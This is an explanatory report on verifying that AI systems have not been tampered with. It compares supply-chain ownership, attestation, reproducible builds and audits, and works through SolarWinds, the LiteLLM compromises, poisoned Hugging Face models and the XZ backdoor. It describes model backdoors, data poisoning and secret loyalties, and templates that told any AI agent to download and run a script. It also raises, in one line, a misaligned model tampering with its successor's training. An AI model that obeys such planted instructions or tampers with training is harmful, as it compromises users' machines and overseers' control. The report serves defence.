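# Supply chain control as a way to verify that an AI system has not been tampered with

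## What integrity means for an AI system and four ways to check it

In information security, a system has integrity if it is what its makers intended, with no secret or unauthorised changes. The integrity of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is harder to protect than that of an ordinary program because so many parties contribute to it. One company designs the chips and another makes them. Thousands of volunteers and firms write the software. Much of the training data comes from the public internet. Training produces the model itself, a file of numbers called weights that determine how it behaves, and nobody can read these numbers the way a programmer reads code. All these components, and the people involved in producing them, make up the system's supply chain, and someone who tampers with any part of it can change what the finished system does.

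One way to check integrity is supply chain control, where a developer owns or directly runs stages of the chain instead of buying them from others. The other three rely on evidence instead of ownership: a signed report from the hardware about the software it is running, a second party's rebuild of that software from its source code, or an outsider's inspection. How much ownership adds depends on what kind of tampering is a concern and who needs to be convinced.

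### Integrity, secrecy, availability and alignment

Security specialists usually list integrity beside confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (the system stays up). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these ideas to AI. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality, though the original still works as before. An attacker who floods a data centre with traffic until it stops responding breaches availability. Someone who plants a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose, breaches integrity, and may do so without stealing or interrupting anything. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little attention. Outages cost money, so companies fix them, and the research organisation RAND has already mapped how attackers might steal weights, but there has been no comparable map for integrity.

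Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. Subversion varies greatly in how easy it is to detect. An evaluator can find a consistent political bias fairly easily by asking the model many political questions. A backdoor affects behaviour only when a particular input or condition triggers it, so an evaluator who never happens on that trigger sees a normal model. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, where a model schemes for an attacker in all sorts of situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time were not yet capable of this but expected that to change soon. When a change is harder to detect in a model's behaviour, a defender has to rely more on evidence about how the developer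 made the system.

Integrity is separate from alignment, which concerns whether a model's goals and conduct match what people want from it. An untampered model may still lie or pursue goals its developers never chose. "Intended", in the definition of integrity, therefore covers the parts and procedures the developers chose, but not every behaviour that results from them. An alignment failure could still lead to an integrity failure. Developers increasingly use their models to write code and do research, so a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor.

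Because the definition includes the word "secret", a chief executive who quietly has a model trained to favour their own interests causes an integrity failure, even though they may hold every permission the company can grant. The rest of the company and its customers do not know about the training.

### The chain in 2026 and who owns it

Most leading developers now design chips or plan to. Google has designed its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for a decade, and Amazon and Microsoft have designs too, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. It is designed for inference, which means running a finished model for users.

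OpenAI and Google still rely on other companies to produce the chips they design, though. OpenAI (2026) credits the chip company Broadcom with the silicon implementation and networking, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica with boards and racks. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip itself. For Google's newest TPUs, Tom's Hardware names Broadcom and MediaTek as design partners and says the chips are made on TSMC's process. Because Jalapeño is not for training, OpenAI also still depends heavily on Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, and on other suppliers.

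Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still mostly buys and rents its computing infrastructure. It confirmed in August 2026 that it plans a custom chip and is building a team to design it. *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) relays a report that Samsung may manufacture the chip. Anthropic continues to use hardware from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, according to *Anthropic to develop custom AI chips for Claude* (Mullick, 2026). It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had yet to start, according to an account of its share sale filing in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The filing also contains plans for data centres of its own, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567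 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Protection from tampering seems to be at most a by-product of all this. OpenAI gives speed, reliability and cost as its reasons, and Axios describes the wider trend as a way to save money, meet demand and rely less on Nvidia.

Firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls a piece of hardware, normally comes from the hardware's maker. A developer that buys Nvidia's chips also gets Nvidia's firmware and drivers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance released with agencies from seven other countries, warns that the firmware and drivers of AI chips add new places to attack. It recommends that organisations enforce signed firmware and verified boot, so that a machine won't start on code without an approved signature. This blocks firmware from unapproved sources but doesn't protect against a compromised vendor.

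No single organisation controls the software stage. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measures a reference set of 48 open-source projects that organisations use in production to build and run AI. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are other packages they need to work. Following those packages' own dependencies leads to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A leading developer writes a lot of its own software and will not use this exact set, but it seems very unlikely that any company would rewrite everything it borrows.

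Of all the stages, ownership gives a developer the least control over data. A developer owns its copy of the training data, but strangers wrote most of the text and outside vendors often supplied the labels. Data poisoning means planting material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can do this by publishing the material on the open web, without access to the developer's systems. Developers also train on text generated by earlier models, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that a compromised model could pass on a hidden loyalty that way.

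The developer has the most control over training and weights. It runs the training itself, though often on rented machines, and most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private. Here, Banerjee and Aarne worry that someone could train a poisoned model elsewhere and replace the real weights with that model's.

Serving, the stage at which customers use the model, often involves more than one company. Amazon sells Claude to businesses through its Bedrock platform, and Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over a decade to Amazon's chips and cloud, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI plans to install Jalapeño in data centres with Microsoft and other partners. At this stage, operators can change much of the system without altering the original weights file. They compress models by storing the weights at lower precision, which can affect accuracy. They also filter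 the output and set rules for which version of a model answers which customer.

Every stage of the supply chain involves people, some of whom the developer does not employ. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that some workers at its data-labelling firms had exploited a security flaw to get an API key, a credential for calling its models from software. They had then used models they did not need for their jobs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights. No model was altered, but the incident shows that a developer must control contractors' access as well as that of its own staff. People with legitimate access can do more harm, and xAI and OpenAI have both had to deal with unauthorised changes by insiders.

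### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

Suppose a developer publishes a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, and a customer downloads it. The customer can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one the developer published. If the two match, the customer has the same file the developer fingerprinted, so it was not damaged or replaced on the way. The file may still have been unsound to begin with. According to the Australian guidance, such checks verify data against its source and miss any modification made before publication. The customer also needs to get the reference hash from somewhere the attacker cannot edit.

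A digital signature deals with that last difficulty. It is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved the file, so the customer only needs to know which key is the developer's. But an attacker can sign anything by stealing the key or by breaking into the automated system that builds and signs releases. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the early 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used AI software package, as a case of the second kind, in which the legitimate build system published the malicious release.

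A provenance record, usually signed, states what a file was made from, by whom and by what process. Its value depends on whether anyone can check these claims. With ordinary software, a second party can often repeat the process and compare hashes. This doesn't work for a trained model, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights. Chips schedule parallel calculations in varying order, and the resulting rounding differences build up over millions of steps. An attacker who controls the training cluster can therefore produce a backdoored checkpoint with a provenance record that looks valid. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that existing frameworks for such records only replace the need to trust the file with the need to trust whoever signs the record.

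That seems right for training itself but too pessimistic for the rest of the pipeline. Cesarano and Monperrus themselves note that steps such as preparing data or compressing a finished model can give the same output every time, so an ordinary hash comparison works for them. They suggest checking those steps that way and saving the harder kinds of evidence for training.

### Four approaches and whom each one asks us to trust

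| Approach | Question it answers | Whom we have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who had the chance to change this? | The owner, its managers and staff, and the suppliers of whatever it still buys |
| Remote attestation | Which software is this machine running? | The chip's maker, and the secrecy of the keys inside the chip |
| Reproducible builds | Does this program come from this source code? | At least one independent rebuilder, and the people who read the source |
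| Outside audit | Does the system, or the process behind it, hold up on inspection? | The auditor, and the developer's honesty about what it handed over |

In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running, and a distant party can check that statement. Every such scheme relies on a root of trust, a component that must be trustworthy for the other checks to be valid. Here the root is usually a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of tampering, so if the developer loaded a backdoored model, an accurate attestation will confirm that the backdoored model is running.

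A reproducible build gives bit-for-bit the same output whenever anyone builds the same source in the specified environment. Users then don't need to trust the original builder, provided someone honest repeats the build. The Australian guidance extends the idea to models. Developers would release the components with build instructions, and users would assemble the model and compare checksums. This could work for packaging and conversion, but probably not for training a large model from scratch, given the finding that training never produces the same weights twice.

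Unlike the other approaches, an outside audit can examine the model itself. How much the auditor learns depends on access. Banerjee and Aarne think that prompting a model and reading its answers is unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties, and they favour examining the weights as well. Only the developer can grant access to the weights, which is one reason the Australian guidance suggests that customers consider writing audit rights into their contracts.

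Unlike these methods, ownership gives evidence only to the developer, which can read the logs, open the machines and question the staff if it runs its own servers. Customers and regulators have to take the developer's word that it did so. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, while customers had no way to go back to the earlier version and no public record of what had changed. Nothing suggests tampering in that case, but customers could not have told from the scores whether the cause was an authorised update or a malicious swap, even if OpenAI had owned more data centres.

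When a company owns more of the supply chain, an outsider may even be worse off in one respect, because the same few executives can reach more of its stages. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as an insider risk who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

Outsiders have one option that needs little cooperation. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. This is sensible, but the developers are less independent than they appear, because many of them rely on TSMC's factories, Nvidia's chips and the same open-source packages.

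### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each of the eight stages above (chips, firmware, software, data, training, weights, serving and staff) has a 2% chance of compromise, independent of the others. The chance that all eight stay sound is 0.98^8, or about 85%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 15%.

Adding an independent check that catches 80% of tampering, wherever it happens, lowers the figure from 15% to about 3%, because the check misses one case in five. If the check instead relies on the same root of trust that the attacker has compromised, such as a signing key, it catches nothing and the figure stays at 15%.

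On these figures, ownership is well worth having because it reduces the 2% risk of compromise at each stage. If a developer takes all eight stages in-house and halves the risk at each to 1%, the chance of a compromise somewhere drops to 1 − 0.99^8, or about 7.7%. The independent check cuts that to about 1.5%.

One company tends to run its stages with the same administrators, login system and keys, so failures become correlated. Correlation alone can lower the risk. If all eight stages only ever failed together, at 2%, the chance of any compromise would be 2% instead of 15%. The harm comes from adding a shared weak point that can also disable the check. If the chance of losing that shared layer is c, and whoever captures it can disable the check, the probability of undetected tampering is c + (1 − c) × 1.5%. This equals the bought-in chain's 3% when c is about 1.5%, which is therefore enough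 to cancel the benefit of halving the risk at every stage.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the company's own systems control the check. If an outsider runs the check with separate keys, it still catches 80% of tampering after the shared layer is compromised, and c can rise to nearly 8% before ownership is no longer worthwhile.

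## SolarWinds and LiteLLM: malicious code released by the maker's own systems

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. The company wrote Orion, compiled it on its own machines and signed it with its own key, so it controlled this part of its supply chain about as fully as a software company can. Yet in 2020 it sent thousands of customers updates that contained a spy program, which the US government blamed on Russia's foreign intelligence service. Orion is ordinary software, but AI developers build and release their code in much the same way, and in 2026 attackers twice distributed malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular AI library, to its users.

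### SolarWinds: a change that existed only during compilation

The spies were inside SolarWinds' network by September 2019. That autumn they rehearsed by adding harmless code to Orion, and the altered version shipped without anyone noticing. In February 2020 they installed a tool on the machines that compiled Orion's source code into the program customers run. The security company CrowdStrike later named this tool Sunspot. Sunspot waited for a compilation to start, swapped one source file for a copy containing the spies' code, and put the original back afterwards.

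The stored source code never contained the change, so nobody at SolarWinds could have found it by reading that code. SolarWinds' systems then signed the finished program, and from late March customers received it as a normal update. Customers' computers found the signature valid because SolarWinds itself had signed the file.

SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The hidden code stayed dormant for up to two weeks and then contacted the attackers, who chose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through Orion. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in the campaign as a whole. Targeting so few customers probably helped the operation stay hidden, as did removing Sunspot from the build machines in June.

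FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the operation in late 2020 after its staff noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to confirm logins to an employee's account. They found that intruders had stolen FireEye's hacking tools, traced the break-in to Orion, and analyzed the update until they found the planted code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, more than eight months after the first bad update shipped. FireEye detected the attack through the intruders' activity inside its network, and no check on the software itself had raised an alarm.

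SolarWinds programmers reviewed the source code before the build, and customers verified the signature after it. Both checks relied on the build machines being uncompromised, and the company's ownership of those machines was no evidence that they were.

SolarWinds replaced its signing certificate and redesigned its build process. It now creates build machines for a single job and destroys them afterwards. It also compiles each release in parallel in separate environments, gives different staff access to each, and compares the results before shipping. To tamper with a build undetected, an attacker would have to make the same change in every environment at once. This improvement shows that a company can build some independence into a supply chain it owns. But customers still have to trust that SolarWinds made the comparison. Parallel builds also can't catch a change to the source itself, because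 every environment would compile the same bad code and the results would match.

### LiteLLM in March 2026: a stolen upload token

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets an application call more than 100 AI models through one interface. Many organisations run it as a gateway, a server that passes all their requests to AI companies and holds the keys to the accounts billed for them. A thief who gets code onto a gateway can therefore steal the keys to many services at once. LiteLLM had over 3.4 million downloads a day in March 2026, according to a BleepingComputer report relayed in Slashdot's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI Package Backdoored To Steal Credentials, Auth Tokens*.

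The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, got in through Trivy, an open-source scanner for known vulnerabilities that LiteLLM's automated release system ran. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, on 19 March the attackers redirected version labels in one of Trivy's repositories to a malicious release that collected credentials. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers download packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces these versions to an access token exposed through the compromised scanner.

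Cesarano and Monperrus treat this as a case of the legitimate build system publishing a malicious release. But LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports initial evidence suggesting that the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's source code, stored on GitHub, was unaltered. LiteLLM's account seems more likely to be right because the company could examine its own systems.

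Both versions searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The later version ran every time Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. A mistake in its code made each copy launch another until a user's computer ran out of memory, and the user discovered the attack by tracing the crash to the package. FutureSearch was the first to report the compromise to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

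LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but it advises anyone who installed the library during a period of more than five hours that day to check their systems. The attackers claimed to have taken data from hundreds of thousands of devices, which looks inflated. At 3.4 million downloads a day, there would be about 94,000 downloads of all versions combined in 40 minutes, and many of those would have been older, clean versions. However, one download can end up on several machines, so this estimate doesn't rule out the attackers' claim.

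Users who had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they had set their systems to install one particular version, were safe. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway with all its components, were also safe because LiteLLM pins the versions that go into it.

### LiteLLM in October 2026: the pipeline signed the malware

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline. It separated the stages so that one compromised step would not give access to all the others, and it began signing its Docker images. LiteLLM said that on 21 October this pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

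*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for running AI coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an intruder used the key to enter the platform and took the token the agents used to submit code to GitHub. That token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's permissions. The intruder used it to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

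On the day of the release, the intruder tried to make the pipeline fetch its source from a different repository. The approval rules blocked this, so the intruder used the owner's token to switch them off. The new source was a lookalike called "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" only by a hyphen, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

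Releases normally also needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The intruder had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token would have let the intruder relax the rule anyway. A two-person rule offers much less protection if one account can cancel it, so the owner's account was a shared weak point like the one in the earlier worked example.

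The release contained a program that stole browser passwords, cloud credentials and the AI providers' keys stored in LiteLLM's database. A second program in the release checked every hour for new code from the attackers and ran it. On a machine that trained or served a model, the attackers could have used the second program to alter data, weights or settings.

The Python package was available for about an hour and 45 minutes, and the Docker images for just over two and a half hours. People who used the Docker images had been protected in March, but this time the images were malicious too, because the same pipeline produced both them and the Python package. Anyone who fetched the image labelled "latest" was exposed, but enterprise customers on a private release were not. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack 26 minutes after publication, according to The Hacker News.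 LiteLLM learned of it almost an hour after that.

The signature did not expose the tampering, but the public source code did. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the release's source package with LiteLLM's public history. All but five files matched a version from that morning. Four of the five differences also appeared in earlier legitimate releases. The fifth was an added line that brought the malicious files into the finished package, and it appeared in no public version of the source. Singh needed no access to LiteLLM's systems, but an outsider could not make the same comparison for a closed model because it has no public source.

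LiteLLM changed its signing key two days after the attack and moved to keyless signing in November. Keyless signing replaces a stored key with a short-lived certificate tied to the pipeline's identity, so there is no permanent key to steal. It would not have stopped this release, because the real pipeline did the signing. But it normally adds an entry to a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed. That would have been useful here, because the intruder deleted the records of the release run minutes after publishing.

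### Could a developer own all of this code?

A developer might decide to stop depending on companies like LiteLLM and take over the code itself. The 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured contain about 392 million lines of code, which allows a rough estimate of the work involved.

At a brisk 400 lines an hour, for 1,800 hours a year, reading everything once would take about 540 person-years. A company that signs leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for that, and AI models could do much of the reading. Writing replacements would take far longer, about 39,000 person-years at 10,000 finished lines per engineer per year. AI reduces this work too, but somebody would still have to maintain the replacements, and the reading would have to start again with every update.

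More seriously, reading the source would not have revealed any of the three attacks. SolarWinds' stored source was clean, and so was LiteLLM's public source in both March and October. The malicious code entered while the program was being compiled, uploaded or fetched for release. A developer that rewrote every package would still need a build system, which attackers could break into as they did SolarWinds'.

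A private rewrite of LiteLLM would also lose the help of outsiders, who reported both LiteLLM compromises quickly. By contrast, SolarWinds' closed product shipped with malicious code for months. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the SolarWinds attackers were patient spies and the LiteLLM attackers stole from everyone they could reach, but far fewer people would have been looking at a private rewrite.

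When a dependency does something simple, it can still make sense for developers to write the few lines they need themselves and have one fewer supplier. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the official Python library for the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service with its own code and never installs that library.

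For everything else, the most useful control seems to be deciding what to accept and when. A developer can keep its own copies of the packages it uses, pin each one by its hash, and wait a day or two before accepting a new release. That delay would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, but it would not have helped with SolarWinds, and it also delays security fixes.

### What signed build records would have exposed

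The main schemes for recording how software was built are SLSA and in-toto. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) began at Google, and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it. SLSA defines levels of assurance for a build. At level 1, the builder publishes a provenance record. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs that record. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

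With in-toto, which researchers at New York University started, a project's owner signs a plan that lists every step in the process, who may carry it out, and which files should pass from one step to the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a list of hashes of its input and output files. A user's software can then check that the right people did every step and that no files changed between steps. The schemes work together, since SLSA records use in-toto's format for signed statements.

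A SLSA record would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers controlled the build machines and a record made there would have named the correct source and builder. SLSA's stricter levels might have made the break-in harder. With in-toto, hashes of the source taken before and after compilation would also have matched, because Sunspot restored the original file. But an in-toto plan can require several builders to carry out the same step and get the same result. This would have exposed the tampering during compilation unless the attackers controlled all the builders, and SolarWinds now does essentially this with its parallel builds.

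Either scheme would have exposed the upload step of the March attack on LiteLLM. The attackers had a token for PyPI but did not build their files in LiteLLM's pipeline, so they could not have supplied a valid record from it. This would have protected only users whose software refuses packages without a record. A simpler remedy for the earlier theft was for LiteLLM to identify its copy of Trivy by hash instead of by a version label, so that the attackers could not redirect it to a different release.

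After March, LiteLLM announced that it was adding SLSA records to its pipeline so users could verify where a release came from. Such a record could have exposed the October attack at the step where the pipeline fetched its source, but only if it named the lookalike repository. It might not have, because a build service normally records the repository that holds the build instructions, which here was LiteLLM's own, and SLSA requires only a best effort at listing everything else the build fetched. Someone would also have had to compare the name with the correct one, preferably with an automated check, because the two differ by a hyphen.

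An in-toto plan would have been stronger here because it could have required the files entering the build to match files that LiteLLM's developers had signed. The file with the added line would have failed that check. This would have worked only if the plan's signing key was kept where the GitHub owner's token could not reach it.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither scheme can represent the history of an AI model, which may be built from several earlier models and datasets from different organisations. This seems overstated, because both schemes let a record list any number of inputs. The real obstacle is that a second builder can't confirm a training run by comparing hashes.

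### Signing a model without signing what surrounds it

Developers can sign model files just as they sign software. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends signing each checkpoint and verifying it before the next stage of training. Different teams often handle these stages, and an insider with access to the stored weights could change them between stages.

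A model's behaviour also depends on small text files that accompany its weights. A chat template arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the form the model expects. Configuration files hold settings, and wrapper code prepares the input and processes the output. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) argues that organisations routinely verify weights but rarely protect these files.

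They demonstrated the problem on fifteen open and closed models. The attacker takes a sound model, changes the wrapper and a configuration file, and re-uploads the bundle as if it were the official release. The hidden behaviour switches on only when the two altered files fit together, so a scan of either file alone is likely to miss it. The wrapper then changes the model's answer before the user sees it, while the weights stay exactly as the developer published them.

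The demonstration works only if a secret key is on the system where the model runs, and an attacker who can put one there already has a good deal of access. The general point about unsigned files still holds. If the original developer signed every file in the bundle, a user who checked the signature would notice the changes. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool can do this by hashing all the files in a model's folder and signing the list of hashes.

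Real attacks on chat templates appeared in November 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories there and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In two of them, a Windows program for spying on and controlling the victim's computer was attached after the weights. Their templates made the model begin every answer with a command that would start this program if the user ran it. The other three were triggered when a user's message contained the words "What is", and then instructed any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

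Loading these models did nothing harmful by itself. The 2026 attackers needed a person or an agent to act on the model's output, and antivirus programs raised no alert on the files. By contrast, Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers found about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

A check on the weights alone would have missed the attack, because the malicious code was in the template and the attached program. Malspark's scanner can remove both and rebuild a clean file with identical weights. These models used a format that stores the template and the weights in one file, so a hash of the whole file would have covered everything. That hash would have changed on 26 November, when the uploader of the two Windows models replaced their harmless templates with malicious ones. Anyone who had pinned the earlier file by its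 hash would have had the hidden program but nothing to start it.

Signing the complete file would not have made these models safe, though, because the attackers uploaded them and could have signed the file themselves. To catch this attack, someone had to inspect the file's contents, as malspark did.

### What the allied agencies recommend

NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is the same guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre released with its partners, including agencies from Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. As well as the firmware and file checks described above, it recommends that organisations keep a bill of materials, which lists everything a system contains, for their software and AI components. This list would have helped after the attacks, because many people had LiteLLM only as a component of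 another package and might not have known it was there. It would not have prevented any of the attacks.

The agencies also recommend model formats that store weights without executable code. This addresses the 2024 attack on Hugging Face but not the chat templates of 2026. Their advice to isolate and test outside data before use would be worth extending to software and models, although the SolarWinds code could have stayed inactive during a short test.

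They also advise buying from trusted and reputable providers. This is sensible protection against unknown accounts offering "uncensored" models, but SolarWinds and LiteLLM were both reputable, and their customers were harmed because they trusted them. The guidance does tell organisations to set up processes for verifying suppliers' software. For an open-source package, this could include comparing the release with its public source, as Singh did, but for a closed product like Orion, the supplier would have to let someone else repeat the build.

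## XZ Utils: what reproducible builds can and cannot reveal

Repeating the build can catch tampering like that at SolarWinds, but not a change in the source itself. In early 2024 someone put a backdoor into the source that Linux distributors download to build XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files.

### How the backdoor got in, and how Freund found it

Lasse Collin had worked on XZ Utils and its predecessor since 2005 as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates the first contribution from someone calling themselves Jia Tan to October 2021. That contribution and the ones that followed were harmless, including a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds. In 2022 Collin began receiving complaints about slow progress from two other accounts, along with pressure to hand the project over. He replied that long-term mental health problems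 had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. The attacker probably invented the people behind the two accounts, because their email addresses appear almost nowhere else online. By the end of December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor to the project's public repository, disguised as sample files for testing the decompressor. These files did nothing by themselves. The next day Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 as a source archive, a bundle of code for distributors to build from, with an altered build script that was not in the repository. When a distributor built the package, the script extracted the backdoor from the sample files and inserted it into the finished library. On Debian, Fedora and some related Linux systems, the program that handles remote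 logins loads this library indirectly. The backdoor let whoever held the attacker's private key run commands on such a machine without logging in.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins on his Debian test systems were using a lot of processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 without it. A memory-checking tool also gave errors. He traced both problems to XZ Utils. At first he suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but he then found that the source was the original project. He alerted Debian and other distributors on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

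By then the backdoor had reached Debian's testing and unstable branches and pre-release versions of Fedora. According to *XZ Utils Backdoor*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, it was discovered weeks before it would have entered Debian and Red Hat Linux proper. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues wrote in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) that they knew of no evidence that the attacker ever used the backdoor. Debian went back to an older version of XZ Utils and, as a precaution, stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build machines.

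### How a reproducible build works

To make a build reproducible, the distributor fixes the exact source code and records the build environment, including the version of every compiler and library. Debian stores this record in a small file that accompanies each package. Developers also have to remove accidental differences between builds, most often the build time or the name of the build folder.

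Independent builders can then recreate the environment, compile the source and compare the hash of their result with that of the distributed file. If one machine has added something during compilation, the hash of its output will differ from the others. A stray timestamp also changes the hash, so someone has to find the cause of a mismatch before concluding that there was an attack.

Debian's volunteers spent years building each package twice in a test lab, which shows whether a package can be reproduced but not whether Debian's own build machines are sound. Only rebuilding the files that users actually download can reveal a compromised build system, according to the May report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work. In a talk titled *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), the developer who runs a service that does this for Debian counted about five or six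 such services in all. He wants more, and asked his audience whether they really wanted to trust only him.

### Why rebuilding XZ would have shown nothing

XZ Utils was reproducible, so two honest builders who started from the archive for version 5.6.0 in the same Debian environment would both have run the altered script and produced matching hashes.

Comparing the archive with the public repository would have exposed the altered script, but not the backdoor itself, because the sample files that hid it were in both places. However, legitimate archives also differ from their repositories, because maintainers often add generated files so that users need fewer tools to build the program. Kekalainen, a Debian developer, examined a later, clean release of XZ Utils in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?* and found dozens of files in its archive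 that were missing from the repository, including a configuration script of 26,434 lines. The only obvious clue in the malicious script was its version number, which was 30, while genuine copies had numbers around 3 to 5. Kekalainen concludes that a diligent packager could not have caught this with reasonable effort.

An automated comparison might do better than a person reading the files. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes building the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the two finished programs. Extra manuals and harmless generated files should not affect the result, so a mismatch would point to something in the archive that changes the program.

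The comparison would have revealed the XZ backdoor only if it ran as a Debian or Fedora package build, because Freund found that the malicious script checked for signs of one and otherwise did nothing. Malka works on NixOS, a different Linux system, where the two programs would probably have matched.

Jia Tan could also have defeated the comparison by putting the altered script in the repository, but presumably kept it out because anyone following the project could have seen it there. A more direct defence is to limit what a build script can do. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes isolating the phases of a build from one another, which keeps the XZ backdoor out of the finished library.

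Debian has not closed this gap. Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 important packages in 2024 and found that only 10 used the archive that the code-hosting site generates automatically from the repository. In a January 2026 discussion on Debian's developer list, *Include git commit id and git tree id in .changes files when uploading?* (2026), one contributor noted that about 8% of the source archives in Debian's unstable branch could not be proved identical to those the original projects published. A new service called debaudit now checks whether they match, but it would have passed XZ Utils because Debian had an exact copy of the malicious archive.

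### How much software is reproducible

In May 2026 Levsen reported that rebuilding the packages in Debian's next release gave identical results for 97.2% of those for ordinary 64-bit PCs and 98.3% of those that work on any type of processor. In the Reproducible Builds test lab, which deliberately varies the build conditions, the figure for 64-bit PC packages is lower, at 95.4%.

Debian also changed its rules that month, when its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that it "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the testing branch, and so out of the next release, if nobody can reproduce it. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now, and a follow-up message from Gevers (2026) says maintainers can ask for exceptions. The next release is due in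 2027, according to BornHack's *reproduce.debian.net*.

Python packages, which AI developers rely on heavily, are much less often reproducible. Reproducible Builds' July report (2026) describes a study of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI by Jens Dietrich and colleagues. Two automated tools rebuilt packages from source, and only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds were identical to the published files. The researchers wrote a program that ignores differences it classifies as harmless, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source. This makes the evidence more useful, but users then have to trust that classification.

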